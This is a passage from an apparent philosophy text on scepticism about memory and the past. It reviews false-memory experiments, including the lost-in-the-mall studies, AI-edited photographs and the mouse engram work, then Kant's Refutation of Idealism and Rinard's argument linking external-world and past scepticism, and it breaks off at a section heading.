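Under Moon's weaker condition, people may rely on memory unless they have good reason to doubt it. Some psychologists seem to have given them such a reason by leading people to remember childhood events that never happened. Others have checked ordinary memories against the facts and found few errors.

### Lost in a shopping mall

In the 1990s, therapists and memory researchers argued bitterly over whether some patients' memories of childhood abuse had come from their therapists' suggestions. In a study published in 1995, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell tested whether suggestion could produce a memory of an entire event. They gave 24 people four short stories about their own childhoods and told them that an older relative had supplied the details. Three of the stories were true. In the fourth, which the researchers had made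 up, the participant got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and cried until an elderly woman helped. Participants wrote down what they remembered and later discussed the stories in two interviews. By the end, the researchers judged that six of the 24 remembered the invented event in full or in part.

Loftus and Pickrell's study was small, and they did not explain what counted as partly remembering. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated it in Ireland with 123 people and a detailed scoring manual. They excluded 63 others whose relatives said the participant might really have been lost as a child. They counted a false memory as "full" if the participant substantially remembered the event, and as "partial" if she remembered any element of it, however minor. They did not count speculation alone, such as supposing that her mother would have been upset.

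On this scoring, 15% of participants had a false memory when they first read the story, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. Of the 43 people with a false memory at the second interview, 10 had full memories and 33 had partial ones. The interviewers had encouraged participants to keep imagining the event, which may explain the increase.

The participants themselves were more cautious. Only 14% said they remembered getting lost, while another 52% believed it had happened but did not remember it. Those with false memories rated their clarity at 3.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.1 for memories of the true events. When the researchers revealed that one story was false, 85% of participants correctly identified it.

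Murphy and colleagues also gave extracts from the interviews to 1,006 mock jurors. Of the jurors who read an extract from someone who claimed to remember getting lost, 70% thought it had happened, compared with 58% of those whose extract came from someone who neither remembered nor believed it. So a listener's belief in a memory is only weak evidence that the memory is accurate.

### Disagreement about the count

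Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin examined the transcripts that Murphy's team had published for the 43 people, and they describe the results in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*. They divided the invented story into six details: the child's age, the place, being lost for some time, crying, the older woman, and the reunion with the family. Nobody remembered all six. The ten people with "full" memories recalled fewer than three on average, and two of them did not explicitly remember being lost. According to Royal Holloway's *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), 30% of the 43 recalled none of the details with any confidence.

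About half of the 43 also described a similar experience that may have been real, such as getting lost in a different shop. After excluding doubtful cases, Andrews and Brewin concluded that only five people had a false memory.

| Who counts as having accepted the invented event | Share of the 123 participants |
|---|---|
| Said they remembered it or believed it happened | 66% |
| Full or partial memory, as Murphy and colleagues scored it | 35% |
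| Said they remembered it | 14% |
| Full memory, as Murphy and colleagues scored it | 8% |
| False memory, by Andrews and Brewin's criteria | 4% |

Kimberley Wade, Loftus and others replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that people build memories partly from scraps of real experience, so we should expect a false memory to contain some. Murphy and her colleague Ciara Greene objected to the list of details. According to *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025), Murphy and Greene pointed out that none of the people with full memories had mentioned being five years old, and that the list gives the name of the shop as much weight as the fact of being lost.

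Both teams had trouble applying their own scoring rules consistently. *Is It Time to Leave the Shopping Mall Behind?* (Szojka, Block and La Rooy, 2025) compares how well two people scoring the same transcript agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Psychologists usually want at least 0.7 or 0.8. The lowest figure was 0.60 in Murphy's study and 0.49 in the reanalysis.

The participants' own answers seem the best guide for the sceptic's purposes, because her argument concerns what people *seem* to remember. Seventeen people said they remembered getting lost. Three had said so from the beginning and still said so after learning the truth about the study, so they may really have got lost without their relatives knowing. That leaves 14 people, or 11%, and Andrews and Brewin give reasons to think that some of these were also remembering something real. A woman who got lost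 in a different shop may have attached a genuine memory to the wrong place.

### Stranger events and edited pictures

Other researchers have used less common events than getting lost. Drouin and colleagues describe a study in which 20 students saw a doctored photograph of themselves as children in a hot-air balloon. By the third interview, ten had a clear or partial memory of the ride. In a recent Norwegian version with a Viking ship, eight of 20 did. In 2015, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of the students to whom they had suggested a teenage crime came to remember committing it. When Wade and her colleagues rescored the transcripts to separate remembering the crime from merely believing it had happened, the figure fell to between 26% and 30%.

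A newer experiment also found that belief is easier to produce than memory. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, describes how researchers told 103 people that they had experienced a childhood event they had denied a week earlier. Among people told that it had happened once, up to 52% came to believe they had lost a toy, but only 10% that they had almost drowned. Before the researchers asked them to imagine the event, between 9% and 16% of each group had a false memory of it. Each group had only 22 to 30 people, and some participants may really have lost a toy and forgotten it.

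Making a false photograph used to take a researcher some skill, but phones now edit pictures with AI, sometimes automatically. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 Americans 24 photographs for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for another two. Four groups of 50 then each saw a different second set of pictures. Finally, all the participants answered questions about the original photographs, such as whether a bride had been smiling. They could say they were unsure, but any wrong answer counted as a false memory.

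The researchers had chosen 12 of the photographs for editing. People who saw the unedited photographs a second time gave wrong answers about an average of 2.3 of the 12. The average was 2.8 for those who saw AI-generated videos of the unedited photographs, 3.8 for those who saw edited photographs, and 4.6 for those who saw videos made from the edited photographs. The last group was also more confident in its wrong answers, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.5.

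The edited videos roughly doubled the errors. But these false memories were much more minor than those in the shopping mall study, and nobody came to remember an event that had not happened. Participants had seen two similar sets of pictures within minutes and could easily have confused them, and some of their wrong answers were probably guesses.

*The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested how well people remembered something they had done themselves. Its 184 participants thought of ideas and wrote sentences about them, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, they were less likely to remember correctly where an idea or sentence had come from if they had used the chatbot on that problem. They did worst when the idea had come from them and the sentence from the chatbot, or the other way round. They were right to think they had taken part, but were sometimes wrong about what they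 had contributed.

### Memories made in mice

In all these experiments, people heard a story or saw a picture and formed the memories themselves. Neuroscientists have since produced memories in mice by acting directly on the brain. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Steve Ramirez and colleagues altered brain cells in mice so that those active during a particular experience would later respond to light. The mice explored a harmless box. The researchers then put them in a second box and shocked their feet while using light to reactivate the cells that had been active in the first. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although nothing bad had happened to them there. They showed no such fear in a third box.

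This memory was false only in combining two real experiences, visiting the first box and receiving shocks. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), Gisella Vetere and colleagues created memories without any such experiences. They used light instead of a smell to stimulate the part of a mouse's brain that responds to one particular odour. They also stimulated pathways that make an experience unpleasant or rewarding, instead of giving the mouse a shock or a treat. The mice later avoided the real odour or sought it out, depending on which pathway the researchers had stimulated.

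A mouse that avoids an odour has learned to associate it with something unpleasant, but this does not show that the mouse seems to remember smelling it on a particular occasion. Even so, the experiments make Russell's argument more vivid, because he needed only the logical possibility of a memory without the event, and Vetere's mice had something close to such a memory. The experiments also make Martin and Deutscher's example of an implanted memory, which was purely imaginary in 1966, look less fanciful.

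### How accurate people usually are

Experiments designed to produce memory errors do not show how often errors occur in ordinary life. To find out, researchers need to know exactly what happened at an event where people were not taking part in a memory test. *The Truth Is Out There* (Diamond, Armson and Levine, 2020) used two such events. According to TheScienceBreaker's *How accurate is our memory*, these were an audio-guided art tour and a protective mask fitting that a hospital required of all its employees. Between two days and two years later, participants described everything they could remember. The researchers split each description into separate details and checked all those they could verify.

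Between 93% and 95% of these details were correct, even after long delays and among older participants. Discover's *The Surprising Accuracy of Memory* reports that there were 74 participants and that a panel of memory scientists had predicted much lower accuracy. But participants recalled at best about a quarter of the experience, according to the Association for Psychological Science. If Monday's lunch had a hundred checkable details, Ruth might expect to remember at most about 25 of them and to be wrong about one or two of those.

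Diamond and Levine also tested memory for the order of events. Baycrest, the Canadian institution that announced the results, reports that older adults did worse at this than younger ones. A person can therefore be right about nearly every detail she remembers and still put some events in the wrong order.

Diamond notes that nobody in the main study gave participants false information or asked them leading questions, and that participants had no very similar events to confuse with the real ones. In the shopping-mall studies, by contrast, researchers supplied a false story and then asked participants for more details. The two sets of results therefore do not conflict.

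Psychologists who study eyewitnesses disagree about which conditions are more typical. In 2018 John Wixted, Laura Mickes and Ronald Fisher argued that courts and researchers had judged witnesses too harshly. They said a highly confident witness is usually right, as long as her memory is uncontaminated and the police interview her properly.

Wade, Nash and Lindsay, in *Reasons to Doubt the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, accept this but doubt that such conditions are common. Witnesses often discuss a crime before they talk to the police. In a survey of more than 600 American law enforcement agencies, fewer than a third followed some of the recommended procedures for identifying suspects. False information can also make people more confident in a mistaken memory than in a correct one. In one study, about 10% of what witnesses reported with absolute certainty was wrong, even under good conditions.

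That is close to the error rate in Diamond's study. The two sides disagree mainly about how often someone interferes with people's memories, and agree fairly well about how memory performs without interference.

### What the experiments take for granted

These results give people good reasons to doubt some of their memories. If Ruth began to remember a June snowfall only after her grandmother had described it several times and urged her to picture it, she should trust that memory less. Her memory of Monday's lunch is recent and came to her unprompted, so she has much less reason to doubt it.

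These conclusions depend on assuming that there was a past. To call a memory false, a researcher needs some other evidence of what happened. Diamond's team knew the route of the art tour, and Pataranutaporn's team had the original photographs. Murphy's team had only the word of a relative, so they were checking one person's memory against another's. Koriat and his co-authors (2000) say that research on accuracy rests on a "correspondence metaphor", in which a memory is good to the extent that it matches past events, so measuring accuracy requires access to both the memory and the events.

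In *False Memories and Real Epistemic Problems*, Brown and Reavey conclude, more radically, that every memory is only "relatively falsified" or not yet falsified, because people always decide whether a memory is true by some local procedure, such as a court's or a clinic's. They are right that researchers depend on procedures, but it does not follow that the truth of a memory does. A participant either got lost in Dunnes Stores or did not, even if her mother has forgotten and no record survives.

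A sceptic cannot simply cite this research as evidence that all memories are false, because if the world began five minutes ago, Loftus and Pickrell never interviewed anyone and the experiments described in the journals did not take place. But she could still use the research by trusting memory only for the sake of argument. If psychologists who trusted memories and records had found that most of what people remember is wrong, relying on memory would have given us a reason to distrust it, just as relying on Fumerton's eight ball does when it answers "No".

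This strategy is legitimate, but the results do not support it. In Diamond's study, more than 90% of the details people recalled were correct, and in Murphy's, most people did not remember the invented event even after two interviews designed to make them do so. Worse results would have shown only that memory and records are poor evidence about the past, not that there was no past. The actual results do not prove that memory is reliable either, since psychologists have to rely on memory to obtain them.

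### Whether accurate memories give knowledge

Frise argues in *You don't know what happened* that episodic memory, our memory of events, rarely gives us knowledge of the past by itself, even though he accepts that it is usually accurate and can strongly justify our beliefs.

His first argument concerns how people think memory works:

1. A person does not know something if her justification for it depends essentially on a falsehood.
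2. Most people assume that memory works like an archive, which stores copies of experiences and hands them back unchanged.
3. Their justification for believing what they recall depends on this assumption, because they have no other account of how a recollection could put them in touch with the past.
4. The assumption is false, because memory edits what it stores and partly rebuilds it at each recollection.
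5. So most people do not know past events by recalling them.

On Frise's view, most people who recall an event are therefore like the observer who correctly expected the mail because of a Halloween costume.

The third premise is the weakest. A small child who remembers the biscuit she has just eaten probably has no theory of memory. Adults who have a theory may not need it to know what they remember, just as people who believed that the eyes send out rays could still know what they saw. Frise notes that if false popular theories prevent knowledge, we probably know much less than we thought about many other subjects.

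Frise's second argument does not depend on the archive theory. Memory is often wrong in ways that matter. If a person has evidence of this, it weakens her justification for nearly everything she recalls, and Frise thinks even a slight weakening is enough to prevent knowledge. She could check a visual illusion with a ruler, but if she checks one memory against another, she may rebuild the second to fit the first. If she has no such evidence, any justification strong enough for knowledge depends on the false assumption that memory is rarely wrong in such ways.

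Suppose Ruth has read about the shopping-mall studies. How much they should trouble her depends on what she claims to know. They give her a reason to be less sure that her brother ordered soup. But errors in the details of an event do not suggest that the event never happened, and researchers who try to make people remember a whole event that never happened have to work hard and succeed with only a minority. She may well know that she had lunch without knowing what her brother ate. Frise can reply that knowledge requires a higher standard, but if the standard were high enough to rule out Ruth's knowledge of the lunch, few people who had read a timetable would know when their train leaves.

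Thomas Senor is less worried about memory, although Frise considers Senor's view compatible with his own because it concerns justification and not knowledge. Senor, a reliabilist, holds that a belief from episodic memory is justified, in the absence of reasons against it, if the original experience was mostly accurate, the processes that rebuild and check the recollection usually produce a faithful picture of that experience, and the person reliably draws her belief from that picture. This doesn't require memory to be an archive or the person to understand how memory works. A reliabilist who says the same about knowledge can conclude, against Frise, that Ruth knows she had lunch.

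Frise objects to the first of these conditions because it implies that someone who seems to remember an event she never experienced has no justification for her belief, even if her memory is generally reliable and the recollection is as convincing as any other. Ruth's five-minute-old copy, for example, would be unjustified in believing that she had lunch on Monday, because she never experienced that lunch. Frise finds this implausible, since the copy has evidence as good as Ruth's.

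## Kant's argument from knowing one's own past to objects in space

Ruth has so far been trying to find out whether she can trust her memory. Immanuel Kant assumed that people know a good deal about their own past experiences, and asked what else must be true if they do. He concluded that objects in space must exist. If he was right, a sceptic cannot accept that Ruth knows her own past while doubting that the world around her exists.

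Kant added this argument, the Refutation of Idealism, to the second edition of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787). The "idealist" of the title is certain that she exists but thinks it doubtful that there are objects in space, a position Kant attributed to Descartes. She believes that she is directly aware only of her own mind and has to infer outer things as the causes of what she perceives. Such inferences are unreliable, because the same effect can have different causes, and some of these may lie in her. Kant replied that she could not know her inner life as she does unless she perceived outer things. His proof takes up only a paragraph:

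1. I am conscious of my existence "as determined in time".
2. To determine anything in time, I must perceive something that persists.
3. This persisting thing cannot be a representation in me, because my representations change, and I need something distinct from them to place those changes in time.
4. So I perceive a persisting thing outside me, and not merely a representation of one.
5. So there are objects in space outside me.

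For Kant, a representation is any mental state that presents something, such as a perception, a thought or an image. He rewrote the third step too late to change the main text, so he put the correction in the preface. Pereira (2019), in *The Real Target of Kant's "Refutation"*, reports that Kant kept reworking the proof for at least six years and left ten long fragments.

The first premise is much stronger than Descartes's "I am, I exist". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Arguments* (2009), most commentators take it to mean that I can correctly tell in what order my experiences occurred. It is less obvious why this ability should require something that persists, or why that thing has to be in space.

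### Putting two memories in order

Paul Guyer suggested an answer in 1987, and Georges Dicker later developed it. Chignell (2010), in *Causal Refutations of Idealism*, sets out their version before criticising it. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. I can correctly determine the order of my past experiences.
2. When I recollect two of them, the recollections do not themselves reveal which came first.
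3. So I cannot determine their order just by recollecting them.
4. If I cannot do it that way, I can do it only if I know that successive states of objects I perceived caused some of my experiences.
5. So I know that successive states of objects I perceived caused some of my experiences.

Suppose Ruth remembers posting a parcel and feeding ducks last Saturday. The two memories are equally vivid, and neither feels older. But she remembers that it was daylight and the clock opposite the post office showed ten past ten when she posted the parcel, and that the sun was low in the west when she fed the ducks. The sun reaches the west only in the afternoon, so she posted the parcel first.

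This inference works only if Ruth saw the clock at the time it showed. Guyer and Dicker think that a causal connection guarantees this, since she saw the hands at ten past ten because they were there. If the clock had been a picture on a watchmaker's sign, she could not have learned the time from it, because painted hands stay in the same place all day. Henry Allison, another Kant scholar, thinks Ruth does not need the causal connection. On his view, the sun and the clock only have to provide a common timetable in which she can place her experiences.

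The argument does not cover everything Ruth can put in order. She can hear one note follow another within a single specious present without consulting a clock. Jonathan Bennett pointed out that a person who remembers hearing "mad" rather than "dam" knows which sound came first. Some memories also refer to earlier ones. If Ruth remembers thinking about the first half of a football match while she watched the second, she can tell which half she saw first. Dicker (2012), in *Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, treats such cases as rare exceptions.

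They seem too rare to establish the order of events in a whole life. Ruth also knows that she wrapped the parcel before she posted it, but she knows this from how people send parcels, which is again a fact about the outer world.

### Clocks in the mind

Chignell's main objection is that something inside the mind could replace the clock and the sun. A person might hear a faint tone that rose in pitch throughout her life, or a voice in her head that counted the seconds. She could then order her memories by the pitch or the number she remembered hearing, without knowing anything about outer objects.

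Guyer and Dicker accept that there could be such people but deny that we are among them. Dicker says that our experiences do not come with "little clocks" like the one in the corner of a televised match. Memories also do not feel more "past" the older they are. If they did, Ruth could tell from that feeling alone whether the parcel or the ducks came first.

This makes the second premise a fact about human psychology that could have been otherwise. Chignell thinks the argument therefore fails as a reading of Kant, who offered a strict proof and held that such proofs cannot depend on facts of this kind. Dicker answered in 2011 that an inner clock would not work anyway, because a person could not encounter it again, as she can the town clock. Chignell (2011), in *Causal Refutations of Idealism Revisited*, replied that someone with a digital clock in the corner of her visual field would seem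 to encounter the same clock all her life. Even if a new clock appeared at every instant, the numbers would only need to come in the right order.

Chignell has the stronger argument here. James Van Cleve describes an even simpler case, in which a brief flash in a person's visual field shows the date and time once a second. Nothing in her mind persists from one flash to the next, yet she can still put her memories in order. So Kant's second step, that determining times requires something that persists, is false as a general claim.

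For Ruth's purposes, it may not matter whether the premise is a necessary truth. If she has no inner clock, she has to rely on outer ones. But her evidence that she has never had an inner clock comes mostly from memory. She can notice that no voice is counting now, but to know that none was counting on Saturday, she has to remember Saturday. So she needs memory for the second premise as well as the first.

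Chignell also asks why Ruth herself could not be the thing that persists. Many commentators answer, with David Hume, that when we look into our minds we find only passing thoughts and feelings, never a self that has them. Chignell replies that we also perceive a table only through its states and properties, yet we still count as perceiving the table. In *Can't Kant Cognize Himself?* (2017), he calls this a problem for almost every interpretation of the Refutation.

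A related objection is that Ruth's outer clocks need not be real in the ordinary sense. George Berkeley held that physical things exist only as ideas that somebody perceives. A sun of this kind would still appear in the east and later in the west, so Ruth could still use it to order her memories. A brain in a vat could do the same, provided that its signals made the sun seem to cross the sky regularly. It could correctly work out that its experience of posting a parcel came before its experience of feeding ducks, although it had never done either.

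Dicker's requirement that we *perceive* the objects is meant to exclude hidden causes such as the machinery of the vat. He argues that, unless we have some independent reason to believe in a thing, we can match our experiences with its states only if we perceive it. Chignell's counterexample is someone who decides to think of Athena whenever his ankle hurts and of Hermes whenever his hip does, and so matches his pains with gods he has never perceived and has no reason to believe in. This is not very convincing, because he has matched his pains only with thoughts about gods, which would not help him find out which pain came first. The brain in a vat is a more serious difficulty, since it can rely on regular appearances without knowing what produces them.

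### A sceptic who doubts memory

These objections all allow that Ruth knows the order of her past experiences. Chignell asks what kind of sceptic would grant this. A sceptic who takes Russell's hypothesis seriously would not, because if the world began five minutes ago, Ruth had no experiences on Saturday and there is no order for her to know. A milder sceptic might accept that she has a long past but suggest that her apparent memories put events in the wrong order. This sceptic would also reject the first premise.

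Ruth cannot use the clock and the sun to answer either of them. She no longer sees the clock at ten past ten and has only an apparent memory of seeing it, which is open to the same doubt as her apparent memory of the parcel. Her five-minute-old copy would also seem to remember the clock and the low sun, and would reason just as well to the same conclusion, although it had never posted a parcel or fed any ducks.

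It is unclear whether Descartes would have granted Kant's premise that one knows one's own past. He calls his memory deceitful in the Second Meditation, but in the Third he states as a fact that he remembers having existed before, and uses this to explain where his idea of duration comes from. Pereira quotes Luigi Caranti's point that a sceptic who is certain of "I am" only for the instant he thinks it could ignore Kant's proof.

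Pereira concludes that the Refutation fails against global scepticism, which casts doubt on all our ordinary beliefs at once, but works against a more limited opponent. He thinks Kant was writing against Moses Mendelssohn, a German contemporary who accepted that his mental states changed over time but thought any inference from them to outer things was uncertain. Kant is entitled to his first premise against such an opponent. In *Kant and Mendelssohn about Idealism* (de Sá Pereira 2025), he adds that nothing in Kant's writings suggests that global scepticism was ever his target.

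Kant's argument is also weak against a skeptic who accepts that we once perceived outer objects but doubts that we still do. Chignell imagines a person whom a demon attacks in middle age. Until then she lived among real clocks and ponds, and she correctly orders her memories by them. Since the attack, everything she perceives has been an illusion. The premises of the Guyer and Dicker argument are true of her, so they show at most that there *were* outer objects that she perceived.

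### Starting from a weaker premise

Dicker tried to answer the doubt about memory by claiming less. His revised first premise is only that I *seem* to be able to determine the order of my past experiences. The conclusion is that I *conceive* of some of my experiences as effects of outer objects that I perceive.

Chignell objects that Dicker has confused two abilities. A woman who has had a blow to the head may be able to say in what order the evening's events seem to her to have happened, but have no confidence that she can work out their real order. She has the first ability without even seeming to have the second, so Dicker needs a further argument to get from one to the other. He could repair this step, but a more basic problem would remain. A sceptic can accept that Ruth *thinks* of the town clock as the cause of what she saw, since her five-minute-old copy thinks of it in the same way.

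Barry Stroud had raised this problem for transcendental arguments in general in 1968. Such an argument starts from some feature of our thought or experience that a sceptic accepts, and infers that something else must be true for us to have it. Stroud objected that whenever the conclusion is that there are outer objects, a *belief* in outer objects would be enough for us to have that feature. To show that the objects exist, one needs a further principle, such as verificationism, the view that a statement has meaning only if we can find out whether it is true. But anyone who could defend that principle could use it directly against the sceptic, without the transcendental argument.

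Stroud's objection seems decisive against Dicker's revised version. It has less force against the original, because knowledge requires more than belief. If Ruth had only hallucinated the clock, she might still have believed, correctly, that she posted the parcel first, but she would have been right by luck. So the original premise is strong enough to support the conclusion that real clocks exist, at least for people without inner clocks, but a sceptic about memory rejects it.

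Pereira's later paper answers Stroud with an infinite regress. Such a regress might begin with Kant's corrected third step. If I used another representation to order my representations in time, I would need something else to place that one in time, and so on without end. But Van Cleve's flashes stop this regress at once, because each gives its own date.

Stroud thought a more modest argument could succeed. If we think of the world as independent of us, he argued, we also have to think of it as containing things that last. Nobody could then discover that people have this belief and that it is false, because the discoverer would have to share it. Anthony Brueckner replied that Stroud's reasoning may lead further than he intended. To imagine people with beliefs about outer things, we have to imagine lasting objects around them, so at least their belief in such objects is true. This would cast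 some doubt on whether we can conceive of people who are wrong about everything outside them. But Russell's world satisfies Brueckner's condition, since its tables and clocks have lasted for five minutes.

### Marshall's version

In *Kant's (Non-Question-Begging) Refutation of Cartesian Scepticism*, Marshall tries to show that real objects exist in space without assuming anything that Descartes's sceptic denies. He expects to persuade a reasonable third party, not the sceptic herself. He considers a premise fair if the sceptic accepts it, or if it depends on an idea she never considered and does not conflict with anything she holds.

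The full argument has eleven steps. The most important are these:

1. I am aware of my existence as determined in time, and this requires a perception as of something persisting, which may so far be an illusion.
2. Every perception results from something that exists independently of it and affects the mind.
3. If I have perceptions as of persisting things, at least one of them fits coherently into my experience as a whole.
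4. If something produces a coherent perception as of a persisting thing, it really is a persisting thing.
5. If I perceive a real persisting thing, I have at least one perception as of something in space.
6. By reasoning like that in the third and fourth steps, at least one real thing is in space.

Marshall thinks he can use the second step because Descartes's sceptic wonders whether her perceptions come from a deceiver or from herself, but never suggests that they come from nowhere. The fourth step is more surprising. It is easiest to accept if being in space is like having a colour on one common view, which holds that a tomato is red because it affects normal observers in a certain way. Whatever causes Ruth's coherent perceptions of a square table would then count as spatial because it affects her in that way.

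This makes the conclusion easier to reach but less reassuring, since most people who ask whether there are really tables want to know more than it establishes. Marshall admits that the cause of Ruth's perceptions might, in itself, be an evil genius, God or an unknown part of her own mind, and that this leaves open whether "at some deeper level, we are all alone".

Marshall sets doubts about memory aside. His argument needs only a perception as of something that persists, so it does not assume that Ruth can put the events of last Saturday in order. For the same reason, she cannot use it to learn anything about Saturday. People in Russell's five-minute-old world also have coherent perceptions of lamps and tables, and are right that these things persist, so the argument's conclusion is true there too.

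Heidemann (2022), in *Material Dependence and Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, finds a different argument in Kant, one that doesn't involve clocks. He thinks Kant's point is that our inner life gets its material from outer perception. Kant wrote that the images in dreams reproduce things the dreamer has perceived before. If all images came about in this way, Ruth could not seem to remember ducks unless she had perceived something in the past. A sceptic about memory will deny that all images must come about in this way, since Russell's people have images of ducks from the first second. So this version also needs a premise about the past that the sceptic has no reason to grant.

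### What the argument still establishes

In *The Meaning of 'Refutation' in Kant's Refutation of Idealism*, Kim (2024) argues that readers have expected the wrong thing from Kant, because when he spoke of refuting a claim, he usually meant exposing the hidden mistake that made it attractive. For example, Kant argued that people who thought buying a book gave them the right to print and sell copies had confused owning the physical book with owning its contents.

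Something similar may be true of the idealist. Kant's argument gives her a good reason to stop treating her own history as secure while doubting outer things, even if it does not prove that there are outer things. Ruth would have little idea whether she posted the parcel before or after she fed the ducks if she could not rely on clocks, the sun and how people send parcels. So *if* the idealist knows the order of most of her past experiences, and has no inner clock, she very probably knows something about outer things as well.

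This is a claim about order, but a person can know that she existed in the past without knowing the order of events. If Ruth knew that both scenes had happened but not which came first, she would still know that she had existed before today. Kant's argument does not connect that simpler knowledge with objects in space.

The conditional claim can also raise or lower Ruth's confidence, depending on where she starts. Suppose her credence in it is 0.9. If her credence that she knows the order of her past is 0.95, she should be at least 0.85 confident that she has perceived outer things. But if a sceptic has reduced her credence that she has perceived them to 0.5, she should be no more than about 0.6 confident that she knows the order of her past.

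## Whether doubt about the external world brings doubt about the past

If Kant was right that nobody can know the order of her own past without knowing about external things, a person who doubts external things should also doubt much of her past. Rinard connects the two doubts without appealing to clocks or the sun. The best-known argument for doubting the external world has a parallel argument about the past, and Rinard thinks it would be arbitrary to accept one and reject the other. The argument about the past then undermines the reasoning behind both, so nobody can rationally accept either.

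### The vat argument and its twin

The first argument compares the hypothesis that the world is largely as Ruth believes it to be (Normal) with the hypothesis that she is a brain in a vat (Vat).

1. Ruth's basic evidence about the external world consists only of how that world appears to her.
2. These appearances are neutral between Normal and Vat.
3. Apart from the evidence, neither hypothesis is more credible than the other.
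4. The closure principle holds for both knowledge and justification.
5. So there are many claims about the external world that Ruth neither knows nor is justified in believing.

The first three premises imply that she is not justified in believing that Vat is false. "I am holding a cup" entails that Vat is false, since a bodiless brain cannot hold anything. By the closure principle in the fourth premise, she is therefore not justified in believing that she is holding a cup. The argument does not undermine a few beliefs, such as the belief that at least one brain exists.

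The twin argument replaces Vat with NoPast, the hypothesis that Ruth is Rinard's one-minute brain with false apparent memories. Ruth's basic evidence about the past is only what she seems to remember. That evidence is neutral between Normal and NoPast, and neither hypothesis is more credible in itself. "I had lunch on Monday" entails that NoPast is false. So Ruth is not justified in believing that she had lunch on Monday.

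Someone who accepts the first argument might try to reject the first premise of the second. They could say that Ruth was never directly aware of a cup, but that she was directly aware of her own experiences on Monday, and memory preserves that awareness. Monday's experiences would then be part of her evidence on Tuesday, and NoPast would conflict with that evidence. But this reply gives Ruth and the one-minute brain different evidence, even though neither can detect any difference between their situations. If that is allowed, an opponent can say that people who see real cups also have evidence that brains in vats lack, and the first argument fails too.

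The third premise is a better one to reject. Vat does not specify how old the brain is, and NoPast is only one version of it. Suppose Ruth gives Normal and Vat a credence of 0.5 each, and divides her credence in Vat equally between brains that last for decades and brains that last for a minute. Her credence in Normal is then 0.5, twice her credence in NoPast. She should be 0.5 confident that she has hands but 0.75 confident that she existed yesterday. So Rinard seems to go too far in saying that any reason for rejecting the third premise of the twin argument is an equally good reason for rejecting it in the original.

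This does not help Ruth very much, because a credence of 0.75 is too low for her to claim to know that she existed yesterday. She could also have started with equal credence in having existed yesterday and in having come into existence a minute ago, which would have made both figures 0.5 or less. Neutral evidence gives her no reason to choose one starting point over the other.

Sider's student handout *Rinard* avoids this problem by replacing the one-minute brain with Russell's five-minute-old world. But the arguments then differ in another way. Someone could presumably build a brain in a vat without breaking any law of nature, whereas nothing explains how Russell's world came to exist with damp shoes and receipts already in it. A sceptic who cares about such explanations could take the vat scenario seriously and still dismiss Russell's world.

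### Reasoning that takes time

Rinard calls reasoning complex if a person cannot hold all its steps in mind at once. Suppose Ruth multiplies 437 by 68 in her head. She multiplies 437 by 60 to get 26,220 and 437 by 8 to get 3,496, then adds them to get 29,716. By the end she has forgotten how she reached the first figure, but she has an answer and an apparent memory of working it out. If she is not justified in believing anything about the past, she is not justified in believing that she did the working, or even that she has existed long enough to do it. So she has no justification for the answer. The same applies to the conclusions of most mathematical proofs and most interesting arguments in philosophy.

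One might object that Ruth knows the answer simply because she calculated it correctly. Rinard replies with the case of Candace, who works carefully through a long argument and then learns that she has taken a drug that often causes false apparent memories. She no longer has the steps in mind, so it seems she should suspend judgement about the conclusion, even though her reasoning was faultless.

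The drug gives Candace a positive reason to distrust her memory, whereas the sceptic only points out that she has no independent reason to trust it. This difference matters in a dispute between Roderick Chisholm and Tyler Burge. Chisholm thought that facts about the past, such as the fact that Ruth did the multiplication a moment ago, are part of her justification for the answer. Burge denied this because he thought memory only preserves the support the answer already had. But he also held that a good reason to doubt one's memory takes that support away.

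Rinard concludes that both philosophers should accept that if nobody is justified in trusting memory, nobody is justified in trusting complex reasoning. This is correct, but Burge would deny that the sceptic has given anyone a good reason to distrust memory. A person who agrees with Burge can reject scepticism about the past without considering complex reasoning.

The sceptic's own argument is complex, since it includes the vat argument, a parallel argument and the step from memory to reasoning. When she accepts its conclusion, that complex reasoning justifies nothing, she can tell that she does not have the whole argument in mind. So either she is relying on a complex argument or she has no argument at all. By her own standards, it is irrational to rely on a complex argument or to accept such a surprising conclusion for no reason. She therefore believes the conclusion while also believing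 that it is irrational for her to do so.

Rinard thinks rationality forbids this combination, and illustrates why with the example of Randall. After studying the evidence, Randall decides he should not believe the stock market will return at least 8% a year. He believes it anyway, and invests all his retirement savings. Not every philosopher accepts the general principle, but without something like it, it is hard to say what is wrong with Randall's beliefs.

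In a related argument from 1991, Crispin Wright claimed that sceptical arguments about dreaming, if they worked, would threaten reasoning as well as perception, and so would undermine themselves. Anthony Brueckner, Duncan Pritchard, and Thomas Tymoczko and Jonathan Vogel criticised the argument. Rinard objects that Wright sets up scepticism in an unusual way, so his criticisms do not apply to the more common version.

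Few readers could keep the sceptic's whole case in mind at once. Sider's summary of Rinard's argument has only six lines, but each line is plausible only because of further arguments behind it.

A harder objection to answer involves a person just like Ruth who can hold arguments of any length in her head. For her the case for scepticism is not complex, so she can accept it without undermining herself, and it seems that Ruth should defer to someone with greater abilities. Rinard answers that deferring in this way sometimes gives absurd results. The enhanced Ruth would believe that such an enhanced person exists, since she would be one, but this gives the ordinary Ruth no reason to believe it. Deferring about scepticism would also make Ruth's own position self-undermining, because she would be relying on a complex argument about what the enhanced Ruth would think. This is a fair answer to the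 general rule of deferring to people with greater abilities, but it is odd if Ruth escapes scepticism partly because her attention is limited, since her attention span has nothing to do with whether there was a Monday.

### Suspending judgement

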